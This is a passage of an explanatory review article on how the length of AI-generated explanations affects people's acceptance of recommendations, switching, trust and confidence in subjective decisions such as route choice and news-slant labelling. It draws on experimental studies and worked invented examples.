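# How the length of AI explanations affects whether people accept AI recommendations in subjective decisions

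## What is measured when people accept or reject an AI recommendation

People now take advice from AI systems on many everyday choices, often through chatbots built on large language models. A chatbot can recommend a restaurant, a holiday or a way to resolve a family quarrel, and can explain its recommendation in one sentence or several paragraphs. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have begun to study whether the length of the explanation changes what people decide.

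A visitor wants to walk from a railway station to a museum and can take either a river path or the high street. An AI recommends the river path and explains why in 25, 50 or 500 words. The 25-word version might read: "It takes five minutes longer than the high street, but it is flat, shaded and quiet, and you have to cross only one busy road." With 50 words, the AI could add where the crossing is and what there is to see on the way. With 500, it could describe every stretch of both routes, including the benches and the state of the path after rain. The recommendation is the same in all three versions, and only the explanation length, meaning the amount of text supporting it, differs.

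The measured effect of the longer text on how many visitors take the river path depends on when the visitors choose, what the researcher compares, and whether a visitor who already wanted that path is counted as persuaded.

### Decisions without a right answer

A subjective decision has no answer that is right for everyone, because it depends on preference, values or interpretation. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues, 2025) describes such decisions as depending on how someone interprets the context, with more than one outcome that can apply. It contrasts them with tasks such as medical diagnosis, which have a "ground truth", a correct answer against which anyone can later check the advice. The study used 101 accounts of possible everyday sexism from online forums. The researchers asked people and language models whether each account was sexist, and did not treat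 the human answers as the standard for the models.

Tasks vary in how subjective they are. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) orders its tasks from highly objective problem-solving to writing about one's own memories. The route choice falls somewhere in between, because a visitor can time the river path to confirm that it takes five minutes longer but has to judge how much the extra time matters.

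A moral dilemma gives people less to check. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its way. The story fixes all the facts, so people who disagree about it disagree about values. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest good for the greatest number, would push the stranger to save the five, while a follower of Kant would refuse to use a person merely as a means.

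Judging the political slant of a news article is a matter of interpretation. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had people label short news items as left, center or right. As a reference, they gave each article its publisher's rating from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of publishers. They call these labels a convention and not the truth, since two careful readers can differ over the same paragraph. Even so, two trained annotators who labelled the study's 60 articles separately agreed on 91.7% of them, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring labels. This suggests that most informed readers would reject some labels for an article even when no label is strictly correct.

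Much research on AI advice measures "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI when it is correct and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies. Subjective decisions can't be scored this way because they have no correct answer. Researchers can still record what people chose, whether they changed their minds, and what they report about the AI. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment that took this approach. Experts recommended a budget for the risks of a flood-barrier project in an invented city, and an AI assistant argued against them. The researchers designed the scenario so that neither side had the correct answer, and they looked only at how far people's confidence and decisions moved.

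### Choosing once or choosing twice

In the simpler of the two common procedures, the visitor sees both routes along with the recommendation and its explanation, and then chooses. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls this the AI-first workflow. It is also called "concurrent", and *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) calls it "immediate assistance". It resembles ordinary chatbot use, where people tend to ask before they have decided.

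This measure doesn't show what visitors would have done without the AI. If 70 of 100 visitors take the river path after reading the recommendation, but 60 of them would have taken it anyway, the AI changed only 10 decisions.

Researchers have two ways around this. One is to include a control group that chooses without any AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divided the drop in disagreement with the AI by the control group's rate of disagreement, which is the most that advice could reduce it. In the route example, 40 of 100 unadvised visitors choose the high street and 30 of 100 advised visitors do, so the advice moved 10 out of a possible 40, or 25%. The study set the figure to zero wherever the advised group had moved away from the recommendation, so this method cannot detect advice that backfires.

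The other way is to give different people opposite advice. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that sacrificing the stranger was right and others that it was wrong, before any of them had made a judgment. The difference between the two groups' judgments measures the influence of the advice, so researchers don't need to know anyone's earlier opinion.

In the two-step procedure, the visitor chooses a route unaided, sees the recommendation with its explanation, and then chooses again. Le and colleagues call this the human-first workflow. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 studies and the one-step procedure in four, with some papers using both. Wang and colleagues used the two-step procedure to study how people judge news slant. Participants read a headline and a snippet, picked a label, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's label and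 explanation, picked a label again, and rated their confidence again.

Only the two-step procedure, in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, shows whether individuals change their minds. But asking twice can also affect the second answer. People may want to defend their first answer, or they may take the second request as a hint to reconsider. An acceptance rate from one procedure is therefore a poor guide to the rate the other would have produced.

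### The outcome measures

Acceptance means choosing what the AI recommended. The acceptance rate is the number of such choices divided by the number of decisions:

acceptance rate = choices that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions

In the two-step procedure, researchers usually apply the same formula to the second answer and call the result final agreement. This includes everyone who agreed with the AI from the start, so if one group of visitors happens to contain more people who love rivers, its final agreement will be higher whatever the AI writes.

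Switching means changing one's first answer after seeing the recommendation, whether toward or away from what the AI recommended. Most switches go toward the AI, but a visitor who first chose the river may switch away from the AI's recommendation to the high street after reading in the long explanation that the river path has no lighting.

A trust rating is how far people say on a questionnaire that they trust the AI. Trust in this sense is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. The paper distinguishes it from reliance, which is acting on the advice. People can easily show one without the other. A tired visitor may follow an AI she does not much trust because she cannot be bothered to compare routes, and one who trusts it completely may still take the high street because he needs a pharmacy. Papers do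 not all use the word "trust" this way, though. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) measured "trust" by how often people used the AI's answer, which this report counts as acceptance or switching, because the researchers doubted that questionnaires track behaviour.

Confidence that the AI is right is a judgment about one answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied explanations across three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty, then asked participants for the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Their exam and trivia questions had correct answers, but for the river path, "right" is less clear. It could mean that the AI's facts are accurate or that the route will suit the visitor. People's confidence in their own decision, which Wang and colleagues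 recorded, is a different measure, and it can rise when a visitor decides to ignore the AI.

The invented figures below show how much these measures can diverge. Each row represents 100 visitors who chose a path, read explanations of the same length, and chose again. Trust is rated from 1 to 7, and confidence is the visitors' average estimate of the probability that the river path will suit them.

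| Explanation | First choice matched the AI | Switched to the AI's route | Switched away from it | Final agreement | Switching | Trust rating | Confidence that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70% | 10% | 4.8 | 60% |
| 50 words | 60 | 15 | 5 | 70% | 20% | 4.8 | 65% |
| 500 words | 60 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 4.2 | 75% |

The four measures give different but accurate results for the effect of explanation length. Length made no difference to final agreement, but the longest text tripled switching. The trust ratings suggest that 500 words put people off, while the confidence ratings suggest that they convinced people.

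The rate of "switching" depends on which changes are counted and what they are divided by. In the bottom row, 30 of 100 visitors changed their answer, which gives 30%. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts only changes to the AI's answer, which gives 20% of all 100 visitors. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the changes to the AI's answer by the number of cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Forty visitors initially disagreed and 20 of them switched to the AI's answer, which gives 50%.

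Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the reason for that narrower base. They define a person's reliance on the AI as a conditional probability:

reliance = Pr(final choice = AI's choice | AI's choice ≠ person's own choice)

When the visitor and the AI already agree, we can't tell from her final choice whose judgment she followed, so the quantity is undefined. The definition therefore leaves out the ten visitors who started on the river path and left it. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a single measure by separately reporting switching in any direction, final agreement, and movement toward the AI among those who first disagreed, along with the change in confidence.

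Outside the laboratory, researchers don't ask people to answer again after seeing a recommendation, so acceptance is harder to observe. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. They counted users as accepting an answer if they carried on without questioning or disputing it. A visitor who responds to a museum recommendation with "thanks, and when does the museum close?" would count as accepting it, but may then go somewhere else.

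### Comparing one length with another

In a between-subjects design, each person sees explanations of only one length, and the researcher compares groups. Wang and colleagues gave 62 people one-sentence explanations and another 62 people three-point explanations. Participants in such a study don't know that other lengths exist, which is also how people encounter explanations in daily life. But because the groups consist of different people, the researcher needs many participants, assigned at random, to even out differences in personal taste, such as a love of rivers.

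In a within-subjects design, each person sees every length, each with a new pair of routes. The study needs fewer participants because each person's responses are compared with their own. But a visitor who has just read a 500-word explanation may find a 25-word one curt, or may guess what the experiment is about and answer accordingly. Researchers vary the order to spread these effects evenly, but participants can still compare the lengths. A study can also combine within-subjects and between-subjects designs, as Wang and colleagues did by varying length between people while showing each person some articles where the AI's label matched the reference and some where it did not.

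The choice of baseline matters as much as the design. Comparing a 25-word explanation with a 500-word one measures the effect of adding length, while comparing 25 words with a bare "take the river path" measures the effect of giving any reason at all. These effects may differ, since one sentence might influence people as much as a full page, or have no effect when a full page has a substantial one. Krügel and colleagues made the second kind of comparison by deleting the argument from ChatGPT's reply and leaving the wording of its advice unchanged. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) also class route selection as a subjective decision. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, they included a no-explanation condition in one experiment and compared a wider range of lengths in another. In the news study, every participant saw the AI's label together with an explanation, and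 Wang and colleagues note that further conditions, such as the label alone, would be needed to tell which part influenced people.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from comparisons of these kinds. The first is that acceptance rises as an explanation grows from nothing to a few dozen words and then levels off, so a 500-word explanation persuades no more people than a 50-word one. The second is that longer explanations persuade more people, and that people given a full page are the most likely to accept the recommendation. The third is that short and long explanations are equally persuasive, and that a recommendation with no explanation may be just as persuasive.

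## The case that acceptance rises and then levels off

Two experiments by Maehigashi and Yamada provide the main evidence that acceptance rises with explanation length and then levels off. Participants chose routes, and an AI explained its recommendations in Japanese texts of different lengths.

### The route-selection experiments

The first experiment compared a bare recommendation with explanations of 100 and 300 characters. Explanations raised both acceptance and trust ratings, but 300 characters did not raise them significantly more than 100. Maehigashi and Yamada then ran a second experiment that added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters to find where the effect stops growing. People accepted the recommendation more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50. Acceptance did not differ among the 100-, 300- and 1,000-character versions, and trust ratings did not vary with length.

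Maehigashi and Yamada equate 100 Japanese characters with about 50 English words, so their four explanation lengths are roughly 25, 50, 150 and 500 words, the range of the river-path explanations described earlier.

In the second experiment, trust was as high with 50 characters as with 1,000, but acceptance was still lower at 50 characters than at 300. The additional text apparently led some people to take the recommended route without making them trust the AI more. Perhaps they learned something about the route from the extra sentences, such as that it was flat, and found it more attractive regardless of what they thought of the AI.

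Maehigashi and Yamada conclude only that, in their study, text beyond 100 characters led to no further change in whether users accepted or rejected the recommendation. They do not offer 100 characters as a figure for other tasks or languages. Even for this task the figure is approximate. They report higher acceptance than at 50 characters for the two longest texts but not for the 100-character one, so acceptance may have kept rising somewhat beyond 100.

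The study appears in the conference proceedings as a one-page abstract, and no fuller account seems to be in print. The abstract gives no acceptance rates, so readers can't tell whether explanations persuaded 5% of people or 40%. It also omits the sample sizes, so they can't judge how large a difference between 100 and 1,000 characters the second experiment could have missed. The explanations themselves are missing too. If the 1,000-character text gave ten good reasons for a route, the plateau would mean that people stop responding to additional reasons. But if it gave three reasons and padded them out, the plateau would show only that padding doesn't increase acceptance.

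### A similar curve in sales forecasting

*The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025) found a comparable pattern in business forecasting with a different kind of text. The study varied how much participants learned about how an algorithm works in general, but gave no reasons for any particular forecast. Participants played the chief executive of a toy company and estimated demand for a new product. A product manager and a data scientist using an algorithm each offered a forecast. After deciding, participants divided 100% between the two sources to report how much weight they had given each.

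The levelling-off appeared in the second of Pinzger's two experiments, in which 90 people made forecasts for four sales regions. One group read only that the data scientist used a self-developed algorithm, another read a short account of its most important workings, and the third read a longer account with detailed examples, deliberate repetition and short summaries. Each version was longer than the previous one by about the same number of words.

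| Information about the algorithm | Reported weight on its forecast | Weight calculated from the forecasts people submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47% | 47% |
| Medium | 60% | 59% |
| Detailed | 59% | 59% |

The step from low to medium increased the reported weight by almost 13 percentage points, but the step from medium to detailed did not increase it further. Pinzger calls the relationship concave and suggests that the slight drop at the end could reflect information overload. However, the drop is far from statistically significant (p = 0.937) and disappears when the weight is calculated from people's actual forecasts. *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI* also raises the concern of overload, warning that too much explanation could lead users to trust an AI inappropriately. If long texts overloaded people and put them off, reliance should fall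 at the greatest lengths, but neither Pinzger nor Maehigashi and Yamada found a significant fall.

Pinzger's first experiment found no significant rise. Among the 196 people in the main analysis, those who read about the algorithm's workings gave it a weight of 57%, against 56% for those who did not. The fuller text in that experiment fell between the medium and detailed versions in the later one, so an effect of 13 points should have been visible. Pinzger suspects the cause was a word-completion task that participants did beforehand, which was meant to put them in an analytic or intuitive frame of mind. Among the 132 people who finished in a normal time, the gap was wider, at 59% against 55%, but still not significant. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes only from the later experiment, which had about 30 people in each group.

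Pinzger's study also differs from the river path example in two ways. A sales forecast can eventually be checked against actual sales, but the choice of the river path can't be proved right. And knowing how an algorithm sorts news articles into positive and negative is a reason to rely on it in general, while "the path is shaded" is a reason to take one route. Pinzger's result makes it more plausible that people stop responding to extra text about an AI, but it can't show at what point they would stop responding to reasons for a recommendation.

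### Why more text might stop making a difference

Acceptance could level off because fewer and fewer people are left to persuade. Suppose an AI recommends the river path to 100 visitors. Fifty would take it anyway, 18 will take the high street whatever the AI writes, and the other 32 are open to persuasion. If each new sentence persuades half of those who remain, acceptance rises from 50% without an explanation to 66% after one sentence, 74% after two, 78% after three, 80% after four and 81% after five. It can never pass 82%. No particular length marks a threshold in this invented example, but an experiment that compared five sentences with fifty would almost certainly find no difference.

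The example assumes that every sentence is as good as the one before, which favors long explanations. A choice between two short walks depends on a few features, such as time, gradient and traffic, and a writer who has covered them can only add minor details or repeat points. Part of Pinzger's detailed text was repetition, and readers hardly noticed that they were getting more. On a seven-point scale of whether they had received plenty of information, they rated the detailed version 6.2, the medium version 6.1 and the low version 2.9.

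People may also make up their minds before they reach the end of an explanation. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) argue that people collect and share too much information because they don't foresee how quickly they and others will reach a conclusion. Much of it may be "lost on minds long made up". Their seven studies covered judgments of peers, marriage prospects and political candidates, among other things, which are subjective decisions in the sense used here. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful repeat, from 2024, by Holzmeister and colleagues, who repeated 26 studies and got a significant result in the original direction for only 14. None of this work concerned AI explanations, but it would explain why someone who writes a 500-word justification overestimates its effect.

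Experiments on simpler decisions suggest two ways in which early information could reduce the influence of later information. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, 180 people watched a pigeon move about on a screen and pressed a key when they were ready to choose left or right. They tended to choose once the evidence reached a certain threshold. A reader who did the same would ignore everything after the sentence that settled the matter. In *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, people judged series of arrows, and the last clearly visible arrow influenced them less the more evidence they had already gathered. However, they did not stop taking in clear evidence altogether. Later sentences would still persuade a reader like this, but less and less, so acceptance would keep rising slowly rather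 than level off. Both tasks are much simpler than reading an explanation of a recommendation, so these are analogies at best.

If early sentences do have most of the influence, reordering the same sentences should change what people choose. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, varied the order in an experiment with 122 people and four leisure choices: a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation came with six sentences on matters such as price, access and availability. In one version, the sentences followed the order of importance that the researchers had inferred from the participant's own earlier writing. In the others, the order came from another participant's writing, from the average of everyone else's, or from a language model that had the participant's profile.

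People understood the explanation better with the personal order, answering 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 64% to 73% with the other orders. They said they would accept the recommendation 39% of the time with the personal order and 41% to 46% with the others, but the difference was not significant. This counts somewhat against the idea that the first reasons determine whether people accept. The idea could still be right, because the price of a concert ticket may be a reason to stay at home, and moving it to the top could then lower acceptance. The typical participant also kept the explanation on screen for about 40 seconds, long enough to read six short sentences. Order may matter more when a text is so long that people stop reading halfway.

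People often stop reading explanations partway through, or never start. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, and in some versions they hid an instruction inside one explanation to check that participants were paying attention. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. A 500-word explanation can't persuade anyone through its content in that time, though it might by looking thorough.

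The 87% figure comes from an easy case in which everyone had already given the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI's answer matched their first one as when it differed. When it differed, they switched to the AI's answer 43% of the time, and the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none. The odds were lower for people who had spent longer on their first answer, which suggests that some had become attached to it. Spillner and colleagues did not compare shorter texts with longer ones, and predicting who will drop out is a factual task, not a subjective one. Still, if people choosing a walk behave similarly, those who already favour the river path will skim the explanation, whatever its length, and accept the recommendation. Only the minority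 who disagree will read closely, so any effect of length on them will look small in the overall acceptance rate.

Some people may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI has reasons, without weighing those reasons. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye-tracking to study how people used an AI's advice on staff rotas. When the advice came with an explanation, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the rota, but they did not accept the advice significantly more often. The researchers concluded that participants had taken the explanation as reassurance and had not examined it as evidence. If explanations generally work this way, one sentence should reassure people as well as a page does. This would explain why acceptance levels off, but not why it rises first. The scheduling study found no significant rise, and Maehigashi and Yamada found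 that 50 characters persuaded fewer people than 300. Reassurance could explain the second result if a 50-character text is too short to look like an explanation.

If acceptance rises and then levels off, longer explanations should increase it at short lengths. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) includes a check on length using explanations of around 30 words, below the threshold of about 50 words that Maehigashi and Yamada propose. A few extra words in favour of the more sustainable option did not make people significantly more likely to choose it (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.84). People chose that option no more often than chance, whether the explanations averaged 29 or 34 words. Differences of a few words are too small to show whether acceptance rises at short lengths, and the confidence interval leaves room for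 a real effect. But arguments about a benefit or about what peers chose did influence people in that study, so the rise that Maehigashi and Yamada observed between 50 and 300 characters may also have come from what the added text told people about the route.

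## The case that longer explanations persuade more

People might keep responding to extra text for either of two reasons. They may treat length as a sign of effort or knowledge. For example, a visitor who gets 500 words about two short walks may assume that the AI has researched them thoroughly, and take the river path without weighing the AI's reasons. Or people may read more arguments and find one that matters to them. Someone with a bad knee may care a lot about a bench halfway along the path, even though most visitors would not.

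Comparing a brief text with a padded one that makes the same three points would separate the effect of length from the effect of the arguments. The padded text should persuade readers better if they treat length as a sign of quality, but no better if they respond only to the arguments.

### Persuasion research before chatbots

Psychologists began testing both ideas around 1980, using messages from people rather than AI. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had people read a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. Some readers expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. They changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. The other readers, who expected to discuss a different topic, responded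 to likability but not to the number of arguments.

*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) reports that in a 1984 study by Petty and Cacioppo, people who seemed to be relying on simple rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. We would expect this of readers who count arguments without examining them. Chaiken's less involved readers weren't persuaded more by additional arguments, perhaps because six arguments don't look like very many. Adding arguments makes a message longer and also gives it more content, so neither experiment can show whether length or content changed people's minds.

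Wood and colleagues therefore kept the arguments the same and varied only their length. The 120 psychology students in their analysis first had two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and another two to list what they had done about it. A week or two later, they read an interview in which a graduate student in biology gave three arguments against preservation. Some students read strong arguments and others weak ones. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83. The long versions were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and people in a pretest rated the two versions as similarly strong.

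Length seemed to affect only the students who had listed little about the topic. The researchers measured opinions on a 15-point scale, where higher scores meant less support for preservation, and adjusted for each student's earlier opinion. The 39 students with the shortest lists averaged about 5.4 after the long arguments and 3.9 after the short ones. The 40 with the longest lists averaged 3.5 and 3.4, and responded to the strength of the arguments instead. This contrast is tentative, because a direct test of whether length affected the groups differently was not significant (p < .17).

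The students also rated the interviewee as more expert after the long arguments (p = .05). This seems to support the idea that length signals knowledge, but the group averages don't fit it well. The long version persuaded the students who knew little about the topic, yet they rated him as about equally expert at both lengths. The rise in the ratings came mostly from students who knew a lot, and the long version didn't persuade them. Each average comes from only 8 to 14 students, so the mismatch could be chance. Length also had no significant effect on how valid the students found the arguments, so the ratings give no clear evidence that the less knowledgeable students assumed a long case was a strong one.

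According to the summary of earlier research in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, more arguments seem to persuade people who have little at stake, while for those with a lot at stake the effect depends on how good the arguments are. The paper's experiment compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three, and gave some students a stake by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant overall effect.

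In the river-path example, a tourist who has never seen the town resembles the students with short lists. She can't check claims about shade or traffic against memory, so she might take a 500-word explanation as a good sign. For a resident who knows the streets, a weak seventh reason might cast doubt on the first six. People probably ask an AI for directions mostly in places they don't know well, so the tourist's case may be the more common one.

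### Length and confidence that the AI is right

Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect with text written by language models. In their second experiment, 179 people judged answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions, with explanations that varied in length and in stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure").

The shortest style gave only the answer and the level of certainty, with a median of 9 words. The short style added a reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The long style had no length limit, and its medians ranged from 64 to 115 words. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the answer is their velocity. The long, confident explanation described the collision, explained why two of the other options were wrong and then repeated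 the answer. The short, confident one included the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions" as its reason, an error that few people without some physics would notice.

People's confidence that the answer was correct rose at each step in length. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

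Bayes factor = Pr(data | confidence differs between the lengths) ÷ Pr(data | it does not)

The Bayes factor was above 100 for the step from the shortest style to the short one, and 25 for the step from short to long. If a difference was initially considered as likely as not, a Bayes factor of 25 raises its probability to about 96%. The researchers used a convention that counts anything above 10 as strong evidence. However, Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. The shortest style also gave no reason, so only the step from short to long shows an effect of making an explanation longer.

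The extra confidence did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.57 for the shortest style and 0.54 for the longest, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, meaning the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference than if it did. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers separated right from wrong much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, but the longer text did not convey this information to people.

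Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. That fits the results for students in the environment study who knew little about the topic, since most people in this experiment also lacked expertise in the subjects. But the flat AUC doesn't prove it, because longer explanations could have had the same effect on people who read them carefully. When a language model's answer is wrong, its explanation usually still supports that answer, and a longer explanation contains more arguments for it. Careful readers with no independent knowledge would therefore become more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

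The experiment also differs from choosing a walk because its questions had correct answers and its main outcome was confidence, not acceptance. Confidence can rise without changing what anyone does. A visitor who follows any advice she thinks is more likely right than wrong will take the river path whether her confidence is 60% or 75%. In the multiple-choice parts of the two experiments, people chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of their choices matched it. Steyvers and colleagues give that figure for all the explanations together, so it doesn't show whether longer ones increased acceptance. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the explanations that chatbots write at the end of 2026 may be more convincing at any length.

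### Switching and final agreement in judgments of news slant

The study of news slant by Wang and colleagues is more relevant because it concerned a subjective decision. Each of the 124 participants judged three articles, which gave 372 decisions. Half came with a brief explanation, averaging 25 words, and half with a detailed one, averaging 54.

People switched labels in 14 of 186 decisions with the brief explanation (7.5%) and in 37 of 186 with the detailed one (19.9%). Wang and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of switching are the number of decisions that people changed divided by the number they left alone:

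odds ratio = (37 ÷ 149) ÷ (14 ÷ 172) ≈ 3.05

The odds of switching were about three times as high with the detailed explanation, and the number of switches was 2.6 times as high.

The difference in final agreement was much less clear. In the brief group, 68.3% of final labels matched the AI's, compared with 75.3% in the detailed group, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .17). If length made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six.

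The counts that follow from the published figures show how the same decisions produce both results.

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| First label matched the AI's | 118 (63.4%) | 110 (59.1%) |
| Switched to the AI's label | 10 | 32 |
| Switched away from the AI's label | 1 | 2 |
| Switched between two labels, neither of them the AI's | 3 | 3 |
| Final label matched the AI's | 127 (68.3%) | 140 (75.3%) |
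| All decisions | 186 | 186 |

The group given detailed explanations started with eight fewer decisions matching the AI's than the group given brief ones. It then gained 30 matches while the brief group gained nine, so it finished only 13 ahead. Most of the final agreement in both groups comes from the 228 decisions where people had already chosen the AI's label, and people changed just three of those. Chance differences in how many of these decisions each group has can hide a real effect of explanation length.

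The effect of detailed explanations is much easier to see among decisions where the person first disagreed with the AI. In those cases, people switched to the AI's label in 10 of 68 decisions with a brief explanation (15%) and 32 of 76 with a detailed one (42%). Final agreement is still the relevant measure for someone who only cares how many people end up following the recommendation, and on that measure the study's results are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a substantial rise.

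Simple counts treat a person's three answers as if they came from three different people. Wang and colleagues therefore also used mixed-effects models, which allow for some people being more willing to switch than others. The models adjusted for whether the person had first agreed with the AI (except in the last row below, where everyone had disagreed), how confident they had been, whether the AI's label matched the publisher's rating, and their political leaning, news reading and familiarity with AI.

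| Outcome | Odds ratio, detailed against brief | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching in any direction | 3.23 | 1.47 to 7.11 | .004 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 3.29 | 1.30 to 8.36 | .012 |
| Moving to the AI's label after first disagreeing | 4.37 | 1.62 to 11.79 | .004 |

When the model adjusts for the different starting points, the effect on final agreement is in the same direction as the effect on switching. The intervals are very wide because only 51 decisions changed in the study. The true effect on switching could be anywhere from a modest increase in the odds to a sevenfold one, and Wang and colleagues call their estimates preliminary.

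The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers repeated the analysis of switching 60 times, leaving out a different article each time, and the odds ratio was always significant and stayed between about 2.6 and 4.2. A model that adjusted only for differences between people gave an odds ratio of 3.05. A model that estimated a separate baseline for each article gave 7.07, with an interval from 2.10 to 23.84, but such models tend to exaggerate effects when so few switches are spread over 60 articles.

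The detailed explanations led people to switch labels, but the switches didn't bring them closer overall to the publishers' ratings. In the detailed group, 14 switches went from a label that differed from the publisher's rating to one that matched it, and 14 went the other way. In the brief group, five switches went each way. The ratings are only a convention, so this doesn't mean that people were misled, but it resembles what Steyvers and colleagues found with factual questions. In both studies, longer explanations had more influence but didn't make people better at judging when to resist them.

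People in the news study rated their confidence in their own labels, not the AI's. Their confidence rose after they saw the AI's label, but by almost the same amount with both kinds of explanation (an adjusted difference of −0.02 on the seven-point scale, p = .84). Someone who has just changed her mind may feel no surer of her new opinion than of her old one. Wang and colleagues didn't measure trust in the AI, so the study can't show whether the longer explanations made it seem more knowledgeable.

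#### Weaknesses of the comparison

The brief explanations were one sentence and the detailed ones were three bullet points, but they differed in more than length. The researchers asked the model to focus the detailed explanations on the strongest and most obvious signs of slant, such as the article's tone and the politicians or policies it mentioned. For the brief ones, they asked only for a short sentence. The detailed explanations therefore probably contained better evidence as well as more of it, and the bullet points made each piece easy to find. Any of these differences could explain some or all of the extra switching.

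Wang and colleagues generated the brief and detailed explanations in separate runs, and the model labeled 8 of the 60 articles differently the second time. In their example, the model labeled an article right-leaning in the brief explanation and centrist in the detailed one. People may have found some of the new labels more plausible regardless of the explanation. When the researchers dropped those eight articles, the odds ratio for switching was still 2.94 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 6.79), so the changed labels are unlikely to explain the result.

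The detailed group also started out less confident, averaging 5.11 against 5.48 in the brief group (p = .012). Less confident people might be easier to persuade. But the odds ratio was about the same whether or not the model adjusted for initial confidence, so this imbalance probably matters little.

A last difficulty is that the study gave people more reason to read the explanation than Spillner and colleagues' study, where people often spent less than five seconds on it. The button for the next page appeared only after a delay, and participants had to write at least 50 characters about why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. The effect may be smaller for people using a chatbot in a hurry, because extra arguments can hardly persuade someone who doesn't read them. The increase from 25 to 54 words is also in a range where acceptance should rise even if it levels off at greater lengths.

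### Detailed explanations for consumer recommendations

Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues tested much longer explanations in *Why should I trust you?*, a study of recommendations for health plans and car insurance. They expected too much detail to do harm by confusing people who know little about AI. In their first experiment, 249 people entered details about their health and fitness on an invented website and received a recommended plan. A 55-word explanation listed the main factors behind the recommendation, and a 120-word one added how the system had calculated it. In the second experiment, 235 people received a recommended car insurance contract with an explanation of 53 or 398 words.

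In the first experiment, the longer explanations raised people's sense that they understood the system and their feeling of assurance about it by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation each. In the second, where the gap in length was much wider, the effects were about half a standard deviation when the explanation appeared automatically. People who read the longer text in the first experiment did not report being more tired. These results do not look like signs of overload, even at nearly 400 words.

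In the second experiment, half the participants had to click a button to see the explanation, and for them the extra detail did not improve their sense of understanding. Their average rating was 3.59 with the long version and 3.64 with the short one. When the text appeared automatically, the averages were 3.88 and 3.62. Nizette and colleagues suggest that having to manage the information added to the burden of reading it. Some people may also never have clicked. Chatbots often put their reasoning behind a similar button, so a long explanation can't have much effect there if few people open it.

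Nizette and colleagues conclude that detailed explanations increase acceptance, but their evidence for this is indirect. They measured acceptance with three questionnaire items about the service, so it was a stated attitude and not a choice. Their article also doesn't compare the acceptance scores of people who read the long and short versions. It follows a chain of statistical links instead. People who read more detail felt more assured, those who felt more assured rated the system as more competent, and those who rated it as more competent were more willing to accept the service. Multiplying the estimates along this route in the first experiment gives

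0.28 × 0.61 × 0.53 ≈ 0.09
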